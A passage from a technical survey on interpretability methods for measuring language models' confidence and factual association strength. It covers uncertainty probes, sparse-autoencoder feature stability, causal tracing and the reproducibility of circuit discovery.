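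They ran each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly. For each layer $l$ and each coordinate $i$ of the hidden state, they calculated how much the layer changed that coordinate. They then predicted the change from the previous layer's hidden state:

$$h^{(l,i)} - h^{(l-1,i)} = b_u + w_u \cdot h^{(l-1)} + \varepsilon_u$$

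They fitted this regression separately to the right answers ($u=1$) and the wrong answers ($u=0$). Each fit is a Bayesian linear regression like the one in the linear memory. To keep the fits small, they compressed the previous hidden state to 16 directions.

For a new question, each regression assigns a likelihood to the change that actually occurred. The method takes the logarithm of their ratio:

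$$\log \frac{p\big(h^{(l,i)} - h^{(l-1,i)} \mid h^{(l-1)}, u=1\big)}{p\big(h^{(l,i)} - h^{(l-1,i)} \mid h^{(l-1)}, u=0\big)}$$

A positive value means the change looks more like the changes seen with right answers. Each coordinate of each layer has its own ratio, so an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 100,000 ratios. Dakhmouche and colleagues kept the 100 most informative and combined them in a sparse logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is right. They also tried three simpler inputs: the raw hidden states, a bell curve fitted to each coordinate's change without using the previous layer, and an ordinary regression without a prior.

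The table gives the AUROCs on the MMLU test questions. Every column after the first also uses maximum probability as an input.

| Model | Maximum probability | Raw hidden states | Bell curve | Ordinary regression | Bayesian regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.795 |
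| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.770 |

The improvement came almost entirely from the hidden states. On Qwen3-8B they raised the AUROC by 0.18, while the Bayesian regression added nothing visible. On Llama-3.1-8B there was little to gain, and the Bayesian score without maximum probability as an extra input was 0.807, slightly worse than maximum probability alone. For open-ended trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues dropped the layer regressions and trained a sparse probe directly on the activations. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy.

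The Bayesian step makes so little difference because the regressions have plenty of data. The predicted variance of a change is the noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the regression weights. With 16 weights and 10,000 training questions, the second term averages at most 0.16% of the first, so the Bayesian regression is almost the same as an ordinary one.

Even if the term were large, it would describe uncertainty about $w_u$, the weights of the regression that the researchers fitted, and not about the language model's own weights $\theta$, which stay fixed throughout. Running the model on another million questions would shrink the posterior over $w_u$ almost to a point, but would add no documents to the evidence behind the model's link from tower to city.

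Other researchers look for confidence in the MLPs, where earlier studies found stored facts. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) add up the MLP contributions layer by layer at the last token of the prompt, which traces a path through activation space. They describe the path's shape with features such as how sharply it turns and how often a layer's contribution opposes its final direction. A sparse logistic regression predicts errors from these features and the maximum probability.

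They tested nine models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and measured the average error rate among the remaining answers as a user discards the least confident ones. Their score beat maximum probability in 41 of the 45 model and question-set pairs. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where their score lowered the average error rate from 50.5% to 28.7%, but for Qwen2.5-14B it lowered the rate only from 11.1% to 10.9%.

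The features are angles and relative lengths, so they aren't changed by the rotations that make individual directions incomparable between networks. A researcher could compare them across training runs. However, they omit the content of the association, so a path that leads to "Paris" can have exactly the same features as one that leads to "Rome".

### Directions built from words of doubt

*U-Space* builds directions for doubt from the model's vocabulary, whereas the methods above learn from answers labeled right or wrong. It uses Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens, which estimates how a small change in an intermediate hidden state affects the final layer, averaged over many ordinary prompts. Combining this estimate with the unembedding matrix gives every word a direction at the chosen layer. Moving the hidden state along a word's direction should, on average, raise that word's score at the current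 or later positions.

The method starts from published lists of 61 words for doubt and 348 words for certainty, and keeps those that the model stores as single tokens. A separate language tool sorts them into four categories:

- ambiguity, with words such as "unclear" and "puzzling"
- incompleteness, with "unknown" and "unexplained"
- conflicting evidence, with "contradictory" and "inconclusive"
- general uncertainty, with "dubious" and "doubtful"

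For each category $c$, the method averages the directions of the doubt words to get $\mu_c^+$, does the same with the certainty words to get $\mu_c^-$, and subtracts:

$$b_c = \frac{\mu_c^+ - \mu_c^-}{\lVert \mu_c^+ - \mu_c^- \rVert}$$

The subtraction removes what the two groups of words share. A final adjustment makes the four directions perpendicular, and together they span the U-Space.

The method scores an answer using the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning, taken two-thirds of the way through the layers. It calculates a number $A$ from the part of this hidden state that lies in the U-Space, and $A$ is larger when that part points towards doubt. The calculation ignores the part's length, so a weak signal of doubt can give as high an $A$ as a strong one. The final score is $A$ multiplied by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during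 the reasoning.

The evaluation used three open reasoning models on four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, trivia, graduate-level subjects and olympiad mathematics. Answer length complicates the comparison, because on each benchmark the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one. Length alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.686. *U-Space* therefore also sorts the answers into ten groups of similar length and calculates the AUROC within each group.

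| Score, compared within groups of similar length | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Doubt directions alone ($A$) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Doubt directions times entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The combined score is the best in each column, but the doubt directions alone do worse than plain entropy on Qwen3.5. Even the best score ranks a wrong answer above a right one about three times in ten.

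Another experiment varied length directly by inserting a count, from 1 to as high as 20,000, between the question and the answer. It used 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and the researchers checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same. The doubt reading $A$ changed modestly and then levelled off. Average entropy fell towards the low entropy of counting, so the combined score presumably falls too.

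*U-Space* also tests whether the directions influence the model. Adding one of them to Qwen3.5's hidden states while it read a simple question made it hesitate or lose confidence in its answer. The evidence consists of individual examples rather than success rates. The intervention changed no weights, so the support for the stored fact stayed the same while the model's expressed doubt changed. Unlike the AUROCs, these examples therefore show that doubt can change independently of support, at least when someone alters the hidden states directly.

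The check on the four categories supports the same conclusion. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms instead of 4, or two financial records that disagree instead of matching. The difference between the hidden states for each pair pointed towards fitting words, such as "dubious" for the kitten and "controversial" for the records. In each pair, the prompt contained the reason for doubt. None of the pairs varied how much training text supported a fact, so they do not show whether the directions also respond to the amount of supporting text.

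### Tracing a "probability that I know" probe

A causal study gets closer to the association by testing which parts of the network a confidence probe depends on. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used probes for the "probability that I know", or P(IK), an idea from Kadavath and colleagues (2022). They had a model answer each question 32 times and measured the fraction of correct answers. They then trained the probe, a logistic classifier, to predict that fraction from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. For a question that the model gets right 47% of the time, the probe's ideal output is 0.47.

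They wanted to know whether the network produces this confidence in the same places as the answer or in separate machinery. To find out, they used causal tracing, but blanked out the subject of a question by setting its token vectors to zero instead of adding noise. This damaged both the answer and the probe's reading. If the same places matter for both, restoring a hidden state should repair the two in equal proportion:

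$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{blanked}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{blanked}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{blanked}}}$$

Here $m$ is the probability of the right answer's first token and $p$ is the probe's reading. Across eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in $m$ for most questions tested. Switching off whole attention or MLP layers gave weaker evidence in the same direction. The size of the change in the probe's reading explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy, and the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations.

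There were exceptions. For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's reading but made the right answer less likely than it was with the whole subject blanked. For the instrument that Terence Blanchard plays, the probe indicated high confidence but the model was wrong. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the probe may track the process that produces the wrong answer here. They excluded questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, because nothing contributes to a right answer on those questions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the cases in which a network has a strong false association.

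This is the best evidence here that a confidence signal depends on the recall of a fact. However, the signal could share a location with the recalled fact without measuring the model's support for it. Blanking out "Terence Blanchard" removes both the link to his instrument and the information that the question concerns a well-known musician. If a probe responded only to famous names, its confidence reading would also fall when the name was blanked out and recover when the name's hidden states were restored.

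### A guarantee over many questions

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal scores for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. It first samples and scores several answers to each of many questions with known solutions, then sets a threshold that lets a right answer through on, say, 90% of these questions. For a new question, it returns every sampled answer that clears the threshold. If the new questions resemble the old ones statistically, the set contains a right answer at least 90% of the time. This target can't be met if the model's samples include no right answer on more than about 10% of the questions.

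Their score measures how much the question $x$ raises the probability of an answer $y$ at each layer $l$:

$$I_l(x \to y) = H_l(y \mid \varnothing) - H_l(y \mid x)$$

$H_l$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens when the unembedding matrix is applied directly to layer $l$, and $\varnothing$ means that the question is left out of the input. For each layer, the method subtracts $H_l$ with the question from $H_l$ without it, then adds up the results. For the Eiffel Tower, the sum measures how much the question favours "Paris" beyond how common the word is in general. The sum is specific to one association and doesn't change when the network's internal coordinates are relabelled, so it could serve as an association strength $a(\theta)$.

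Wang and colleagues rescale the sums within each question so that the best sampled answer scores about 1 and the worst scores 0. This removes most of the difference in scores between a question about a famous tower and one about an obscure tower. They then average each answer's rescaled score with how often the model gave that answer.

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. If obscure monuments make up 5% of the questions, a 90% guarantee can hold even though the sets miss the right city for every one of them. The guarantee also no longer holds when the new questions come from a different field. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that their score helped most in that case.

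### From doubt to weak support

Most of these probes learn from labels that mark whether an answer is correct, which is one reason a low reading may not mean that the training data support an association weakly. Suppose a model memorised the right city for a minor monument from a single page and absorbed a popular myth from thousands of pages. The myth has stronger support, but a probe for correctness should give it a lower reading than the fact. The better the probe does this, the worse it ranks the two associations by their support. *U-Space* doesn't train on correctness labels, but it uses them to judge success.

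Probes might also pick up the difficulty of the question. If a test has equal numbers of history and physics questions, and a model gets 90% of the history and 50% of the physics right, a probe that only separates history from physics predicts correct answers with an AUROC of 0.74, without any information about individual facts. Differences in difficulty alone could account for much of a typical result.

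Probes trained on one benchmark can do worse on others. *U-Space* tested linear and MLP probes trained on labelled answers, which averaged between 0.75 and 0.82 on the benchmark they were trained on but only 0.60 to 0.69 on the others. On Gemma 4, two probes trained on trivia questions scored exactly 0.5 on every other benchmark. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, lost at most 0.04 on average on other benchmarks. Some of the signal is therefore more general, but it may not track evidence.

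Popularity is harder to rule out because it usually goes along with support. Famous monuments appear in more documents, and more of those documents mention their location. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question and averaged the probability of "Yes" over layers and tokens before the models gave any answer. For a small model, Phi-3-mini, this score reached an AUROC of 0.647 on trivia questions, while a simpler score based only on how probable the question's wording was reached 0.618. On science questions, the two scores reached 0.607 and 0.577. Much of the information in the confidence score may therefore come from familiar wording, which gives no direct evidence about a particular answer.

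Length can distort the reading too. The comparison within length groups removes the effect of how much the model wrote, but not the effect of how many tokens the answer's name takes. A name can take one token or six, which affects any score that sums or averages over tokens.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying the factor behind each one. A researcher would invent several thousand monuments and write training documents about them. For each monument, she would independently choose how many documents give its city, whether those documents are separate accounts or copies of one page, how many other documents mention the monument without its city, and how many tokens the city's name takes. She would continue training an open model on this text and then apply a probe she had already fitted on ordinary questions. To vary a question's difficulty without changing the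 training evidence for its answer, she could either name the monument or describe it indirectly when asking for its city.

She would then estimate how much each factor affects the probe's reading, allowing for the probability of the answer. If the probe measures support, its reading should rise with the number of separate accounts of the city and hardly change with the number of copies or of documents about the monument's height. If documents about the height raise the reading just as much, the probe is measuring the monument's popularity. If the reading depends mainly on the wording of the question or the length of the city's name, the probe isn't measuring the association.

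Fact editing makes an easier test possible, because ROME can change the city a model associates with a landmark without any supporting documents. A researcher could fit a P(IK) probe, choose a little-known landmark for which it gives a low reading, and take the reading again after the edit. If the probe then read as high for the false city as it does for ordinary facts, it would be measuring how strongly the weights recall an answer, not how much evidence supports it. A reading that stayed low would be harder to interpret, because the edit inserts an unusual vector that could itself disturb the probe.

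## Measurement error in interpretability tools

A measured association strength can vary even when the network stays fixed, because a probe depends on its sample of data and a sparse autoencoder on its random seed. The law of total variance separates this measurement error from real differences between networks. Let $\hat a$ be the strength that a tool gives for a network with weights $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat a \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat a \mid \theta]\big)$$

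The first term is the measurement error, which is the variance across repeated measurements of one network, averaged over networks. The second term is the variance between the networks' average readings, and only this term shows how much training determined the association. A released model is a single network, so we can use it to estimate the first term but not the second.

Suppose a researcher has ten networks that were trained the same way but from different random seeds. The true strength of the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris varies across the networks with a standard deviation of 1, and her tool adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. If she measures each network once, she should expect her measurements to have a variance of $1 + 9 = 10$, 90% of which is tool noise. Their standard deviation would be about 3.2, more than three times the true one.

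She could estimate the noise variance by repeating the measurement on one network, then subtract it from the total variance. This works badly with only ten networks. If the readings follow a bell curve, her estimate of the total variance has a standard error of about 4.7, so she can't tell a variance of 10 from one of 9. Repeating the measurement on every network and comparing the averages works better.

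| Measurements averaged per network | Variance from the tool | Variance between networks | Share due to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

With 90 measurements per network, the total is 1.1 and its standard error is about 0.5, which is enough to show that the networks differ.

Repeating a measurement only reveals errors that change between repetitions. If she reuses the same 20 prompts every time, the readings may agree closely and still be wrong for other ways of asking about the tower. Refitting a sparse autoencoder also won't reveal an error that comes from always discarding the same part of the activations.

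### Different dictionaries for the same network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's dictionary depends on its random seed. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the starting weights.

The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features of one SAE with those of another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which determine when features are active, and once on the decoder vectors, which are the dictionary's directions. A feature counted as shared only if both runs paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

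On Pythia-160M, a small open model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Training more SAEs slowly raised the share of features that had a match. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10. If a feature for Parisian landmarks were similarly missing from a second SAE, the network's associations with the Eiffel Tower would be no less certain, because both SAEs describe the same activations.

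Disagreement also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design that penalises large activations than with the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number $k$ of features active. Overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

### What happens to the features that don't come back

A feature that fails to reappear when an SAE is retrained could be an accident of one training run or one of several ways to describe something real. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They divided this count by 95 to estimate the probability that the feature reappears.

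The average probability was about 0.75, but most features were close to 0 or 1. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% in at most 5%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 30% on Llama, because the model and dictionary size were different and the matching rule ignored the encoder vectors.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less. The automatic descriptions of the unstable features were mostly about surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

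The decoder vectors of the unstable features were nevertheless concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the main directions found with one seed described the unstable features of other seeds almost as well as those seeds' own main directions did. This suggests that the unstable features from different seeds occupy the same region of activation space, but each SAE divides it up differently. Similarly, any position on a map can be described using either north and east or northeast and southeast.

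Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that this explanation is possible. They built artificial activations from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane were just as real but reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

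Changing the SAE reduces the instability but has drawbacks. The older penalised design left only 0.3% of features unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. More training didn't solve the problem, as about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling several dictionaries, keeping the features most likely to reappear and training briefly from there worked better. The new dictionary was more stable than a standard one and reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but this method requires several SAEs to start from.

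Stability is also a useful check on the tool. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic explanations of them could still score highly. Stability is therefore stronger evidence that a feature is real than a plausible description is.

### Predicting stability from one dictionary

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, and most researchers have just one. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single SAE which features would reappear in others. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one.

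A logistic regression on six statistics separated stable features from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.869. The obvious predictor, how often a feature is active, reached only 0.610. The best single statistic, at 0.816, was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable.

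The features that Lim and colleagues call stable do seem to be the same feature in each dictionary, rather than features that match only because they lie in a crowded region with many nearby directions. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. These results are compatible with the shared-subspace account of the features that fail to reappear.

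The score of 0.869 probably slightly overstates the method's performance, because the excluded features are likely to be the hardest to classify. The labels are also rough, since a feature with a 70% chance of reappearing in any one dictionary would match both others 49% of the time and so would often count as stable. A check with five seeds eased this concern, because the prediction's improvement over frequency was slightly larger than with three.

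The regression still has to be trained on labels from several SAEs, though these can come from a different model than the one it is applied to. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. All the SAEs for a given model were trained on data in the same order, so the study doesn't show whether the features would still appear if the order changed.

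### Uncertainty for a feature or for a subspace

Suppose a researcher measures an association by erasing an SAE's feature for Paris and recording how far the model's score for "Paris" falls. If the feature is stable, she can repeat the measurement with SAEs trained from other seeds and report the average and spread. If it is unstable, those SAEs may have no matching feature to erase, and her single measurement may depend heavily on the seed.

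Suppose the network encodes the city as a vector of length 1 and reads it along that vector's direction. One SAE has a feature that points exactly that way, so erasing the feature removes the whole signal. A second SAE splits the vector between two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to it, so erasing either one removes only half the signal. The measured strength is 1 with the first SAE and 0.5 with the second, even though the network is the same.

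Erasing the whole plane removes the full signal in both cases. More generally, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace. The part of a hidden state $x$ that lies in the subspace is $QQ^\top x$. Another SAE might choose a rotated set of vectors, $QR$, but the rotation cancels:

$$(QR)(QR)^\top = QRR^\top Q^\top = QQ^\top$$

This choice therefore does not affect a measurement based on the subspace, just as relabelling the network's cells does not affect a good measure of association strength.

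The drawback is a less specific measurement. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied took up an effective 59% to 65% of the dimensions in GPT-2's hidden state, and erasing a region of that size would damage far more than one fact. To use the idea for the Eiffel Tower, a researcher would have to find a small subspace that encodes the city and check that several SAEs identify the same one. This remains a proposal, because none of these three studies tested it on individual facts.

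Agreement between SAEs also does not measure the evidence in the training data. A feature for a popular myth could reappear in all 96 dictionaries, but a new network trained on the same text might still lack it.

### Probe directions as a distribution

A probe's direction depends on the examples used to train it. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) modeled this variation as a distribution they called a Gaussian concept subspace. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit a concept such as "bird" and 5,000 that didn't. They then drew 1,000 of each, with replacement, and trained a logistic probe on the hidden states of an open model. They repeated this $M = 1{,}000$ times to get directions $w_1, \dots, w_M$ for each concept.

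They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the directions:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_d^2)$$

The diagonal $\Sigma$ treats the coordinates as independent, which saves computation but makes the result depend on the coordinate system.

This distribution measures uncertainty in just one of the four senses, imprecision in the researcher's estimate, because the language model stayed fixed and only the sample of descriptions changed. Training each probe on ten times as many descriptions would normally shrink the spread by a factor of about three.

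Zhao and colleagues were also motivated by the idea that a concept may occupy several dimensions instead of one. That may be true, but resampling can't confirm it, because a concept with exactly one direction would also produce a cloud of estimates around that direction.

The directions from individual probes had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. Directions drawn from within one standard deviation of the mean had similarities above 0.93, which Zhao and colleagues present as a sign of consistency. But most of the increase probably comes from excluding the tails. If the one-standard-deviation limit applies to each coordinate separately, it leaves only 29% of the variance, which would raise an average similarity of 0.85 to about 0.95.

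The method may still be useful for steering a model. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards joyful film reviews, an average of directions near the mean reached a top joyfulness score of 2.98, and a single probe trained on all the data reached 3.02, though its text was less fluent at that setting. One would expect similar results if the cloud consists mainly of sampling noise, because averaging many noisy probes and training one probe on all the data both reduce that noise.

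### Causal mediation and causal tracing

Probes and SAEs describe a model's activations, but they don't show whether an association affects its answer. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on an output passes through a chosen component. Pearl set out the theory in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020.

Let $Y(x, m)$ be the score for "Paris" when the prompt is $x$ and the researcher fixes a component at the value $m$. Let $M(x)$ be the value that the component takes naturally. For a prompt $x$ about the Eiffel Tower and a prompt $x'$ about the Colosseum, the component's indirect effect is

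$$Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

The researcher leaves the Eiffel Tower in the prompt but gives one component the value it would have had for the Colosseum. If the score for "Paris" falls sharply, the component carries much of the information about which monument the prompt names.

Meng and colleagues reversed the procedure in their causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL. They hid the subject with noise, then restored one hidden state from a clean run. The state's indirect effect is the probability of the right answer after restoration minus its probability with the noise alone.

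Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, to 8.4%. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions around a layer, they recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

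"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests whether the restored states affect the output through the MLPs. The test restores a state as before, but holds the MLP outputs at that token at the values they had under the noise. States in the lowest layers then lose their effect, while states in higher layers keep most of theirs. This supports the view that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact.

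These averages over facts show where GPT-2 XL tends to recall a fact, but a small error bar would not mean the effect is the same for every fact, or even for every way of asking about one fact.

### How much a circuit changes

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers think produce a behaviour. To find one, they usually calculate an indirect effect for every connection on many examples, average the effects, and keep the connections with the highest scores. Calculating an effect exactly takes two runs of the network for each connection and example. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the gradient of the output.

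*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports that the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation across examples of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates that effect, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The variation in the exact effects isn't measurement error, because a connection may matter more for some prompts than for others, but the extra variation with EAP comes from the approximation.

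They then repeated the whole search for circuits on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The three tasks were choosing the right name in a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a later year. For the main test, they used the bootstrap to build 100 new datasets, drawing examples from the original with replacement so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They also tried freshly generated datasets and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts.

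The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit error is the fraction of examples on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
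| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 have about 72% of their connections in common. The low bootstrap value is surprising because the simple averages of two bootstrap samples differ about as much as those of two fresh samples of the same size. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change with new data.

Part of the instability comes from using a cutoff. Suppose a connection's true average score is half a standard error above the cutoff. In about 31% of new samples, its measured average will fall below the cutoff and the connection will drop out of the circuit, although its score has hardly changed. The measured average is much more precise than the list of connections that pass the cutoff. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of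 only 5% of the mean. Anyone measuring an association should therefore report the scores with error bars rather than just a list of important components.

The strength of the intervention also affects the result. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the noise added to the prompt from 0.01 to 5 and found different circuits at different levels. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

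They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They also ask researchers to show how the result depends on the search settings and the intervention strength. These steps would improve a measurement of $a(\theta)$ too, but the 0.8 threshold applies to lists of connections and has no obvious counterpart for a single number.

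### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data would make a circuit more stable only if there were one right circuit to find. In earlier work from 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the usual tests equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it persists with unlimited data. The bootstrap results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because noise can also make circuits differ.

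A comparison of search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama gives a clearer example. For the task of naming a later year, one setting found a circuit of 28 connections and another found a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an index of 0.086). Yet the larger circuit differed from the full model on 19% of examples and the smaller on 20%, so this test gives almost no reason to prefer either.

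Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found similar variation in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They froze the weights of four Llama 3 models and multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They adjusted the gates to improve the model's predictions, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and interferes with the task if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open.

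Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten random seeds. On syntax questions, 68% to 73% of heads, depending on the model, helped in at least one fit, but at most 1.5% helped in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% helped in all ten. The researchers conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that can each do the task.

Redundancy in the network would make fits disagree in this way. If two heads can both bring the word "Paris" to the end of the prompt, pressure to close gates will switch off one of them, and which one may depend on the random seed. The disagreement then shows that the network has a spare route, but it does not make the association weaker. Switching off only one of the two heads would leave the answer unchanged.

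Switching off a head can also mislead if the code sets the wrong numbers to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a common implementation acts after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it doesn't isolate any one of them. In the paper's example, the selected heads seemed to matter slightly more than randomly chosen ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a repeat planned in advance with 500 examples, the p-value rose to 0.274. The paper recommends comparing any such result with matched controls, on data not used to choose the heads.

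### A distribution over the units that matter

When several sets of units can do a task, a researcher could describe all of them with a probability distribution. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, did this for a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. A mask $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that determines which units stay on. The usual experiment measures the accuracy $p(m)$ with a given mask. They turned this around and calculated how probable each mask is, given that the network does the task correctly. They started with every mask equally likely and weighted each by its odds of success:

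$$P(m \mid \text{task, correct}) \propto \frac{p(m)}{1 - p(m)}$$

A unit's importance is 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of the total probability of the masks that keep it on. For a unit that doesn't matter, that probability is one half, so the entropy is 1 bit and the importance is 0.

Suppose a network has two units, and its accuracy is 95% when the first is on and 50% when it is off, whatever the second does. The odds are then 19 with the first unit on and 1 with it off, so its probability of being on is 0.95 and its importance is 0.71. Suppose instead that either unit alone is enough for 95% accuracy. Three of the four masks then have odds of 19, so each unit is on with a probability of only 0.66 and has an importance of only 0.07, although switching off both lowers accuracy to 50%. The full distribution reveals the redundancy because it gives the mask with both units off a probability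 of 1.7%, compared with 12% if the units were independent.

The layer that Nam and colleagues studied had only 24 units, which already allows almost 17 million masks. Calculating the exact distribution for 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor. They also trained a second network to propose masks in proportion to their probability, which came close to the exact distribution with about 1% of the computation. They suggest using attention heads as the units in larger models, but they did not test the method on a language model.

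The width of this Bayesian posterior shows how many combinations of units can do the task, though it also depends on how the masks are weighted. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about the network's weights, which stay fixed. Nor is it measurement error, because the distribution stays wide even when the researcher knows the accuracy of every mask exactly. Nam and colleagues weighted masks by odds because plain accuracy gave a distribution too flat to be useful. In the two-unit example, weighting by accuracy would lower the probability that the necessary unit is on from 0.95 to 0.66.

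In the Eiffel Tower example, a wide distribution could mean that the network has many routes to "Paris". Even if little text supported that answer, it would then be harder to disrupt than one that depends on a single attention head.

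## Repeated training and known answers as a yardstick

The direct way to measure how much an association varies across retrainings is to train the model many times and compare the association strength $a(\theta)$ across the resulting networks. This takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers want to estimate the spread from one trained network. They can check the estimate on models small enough to retrain many times, but first they have to decide which spread counts as the right answer.

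### Model families with several seeds

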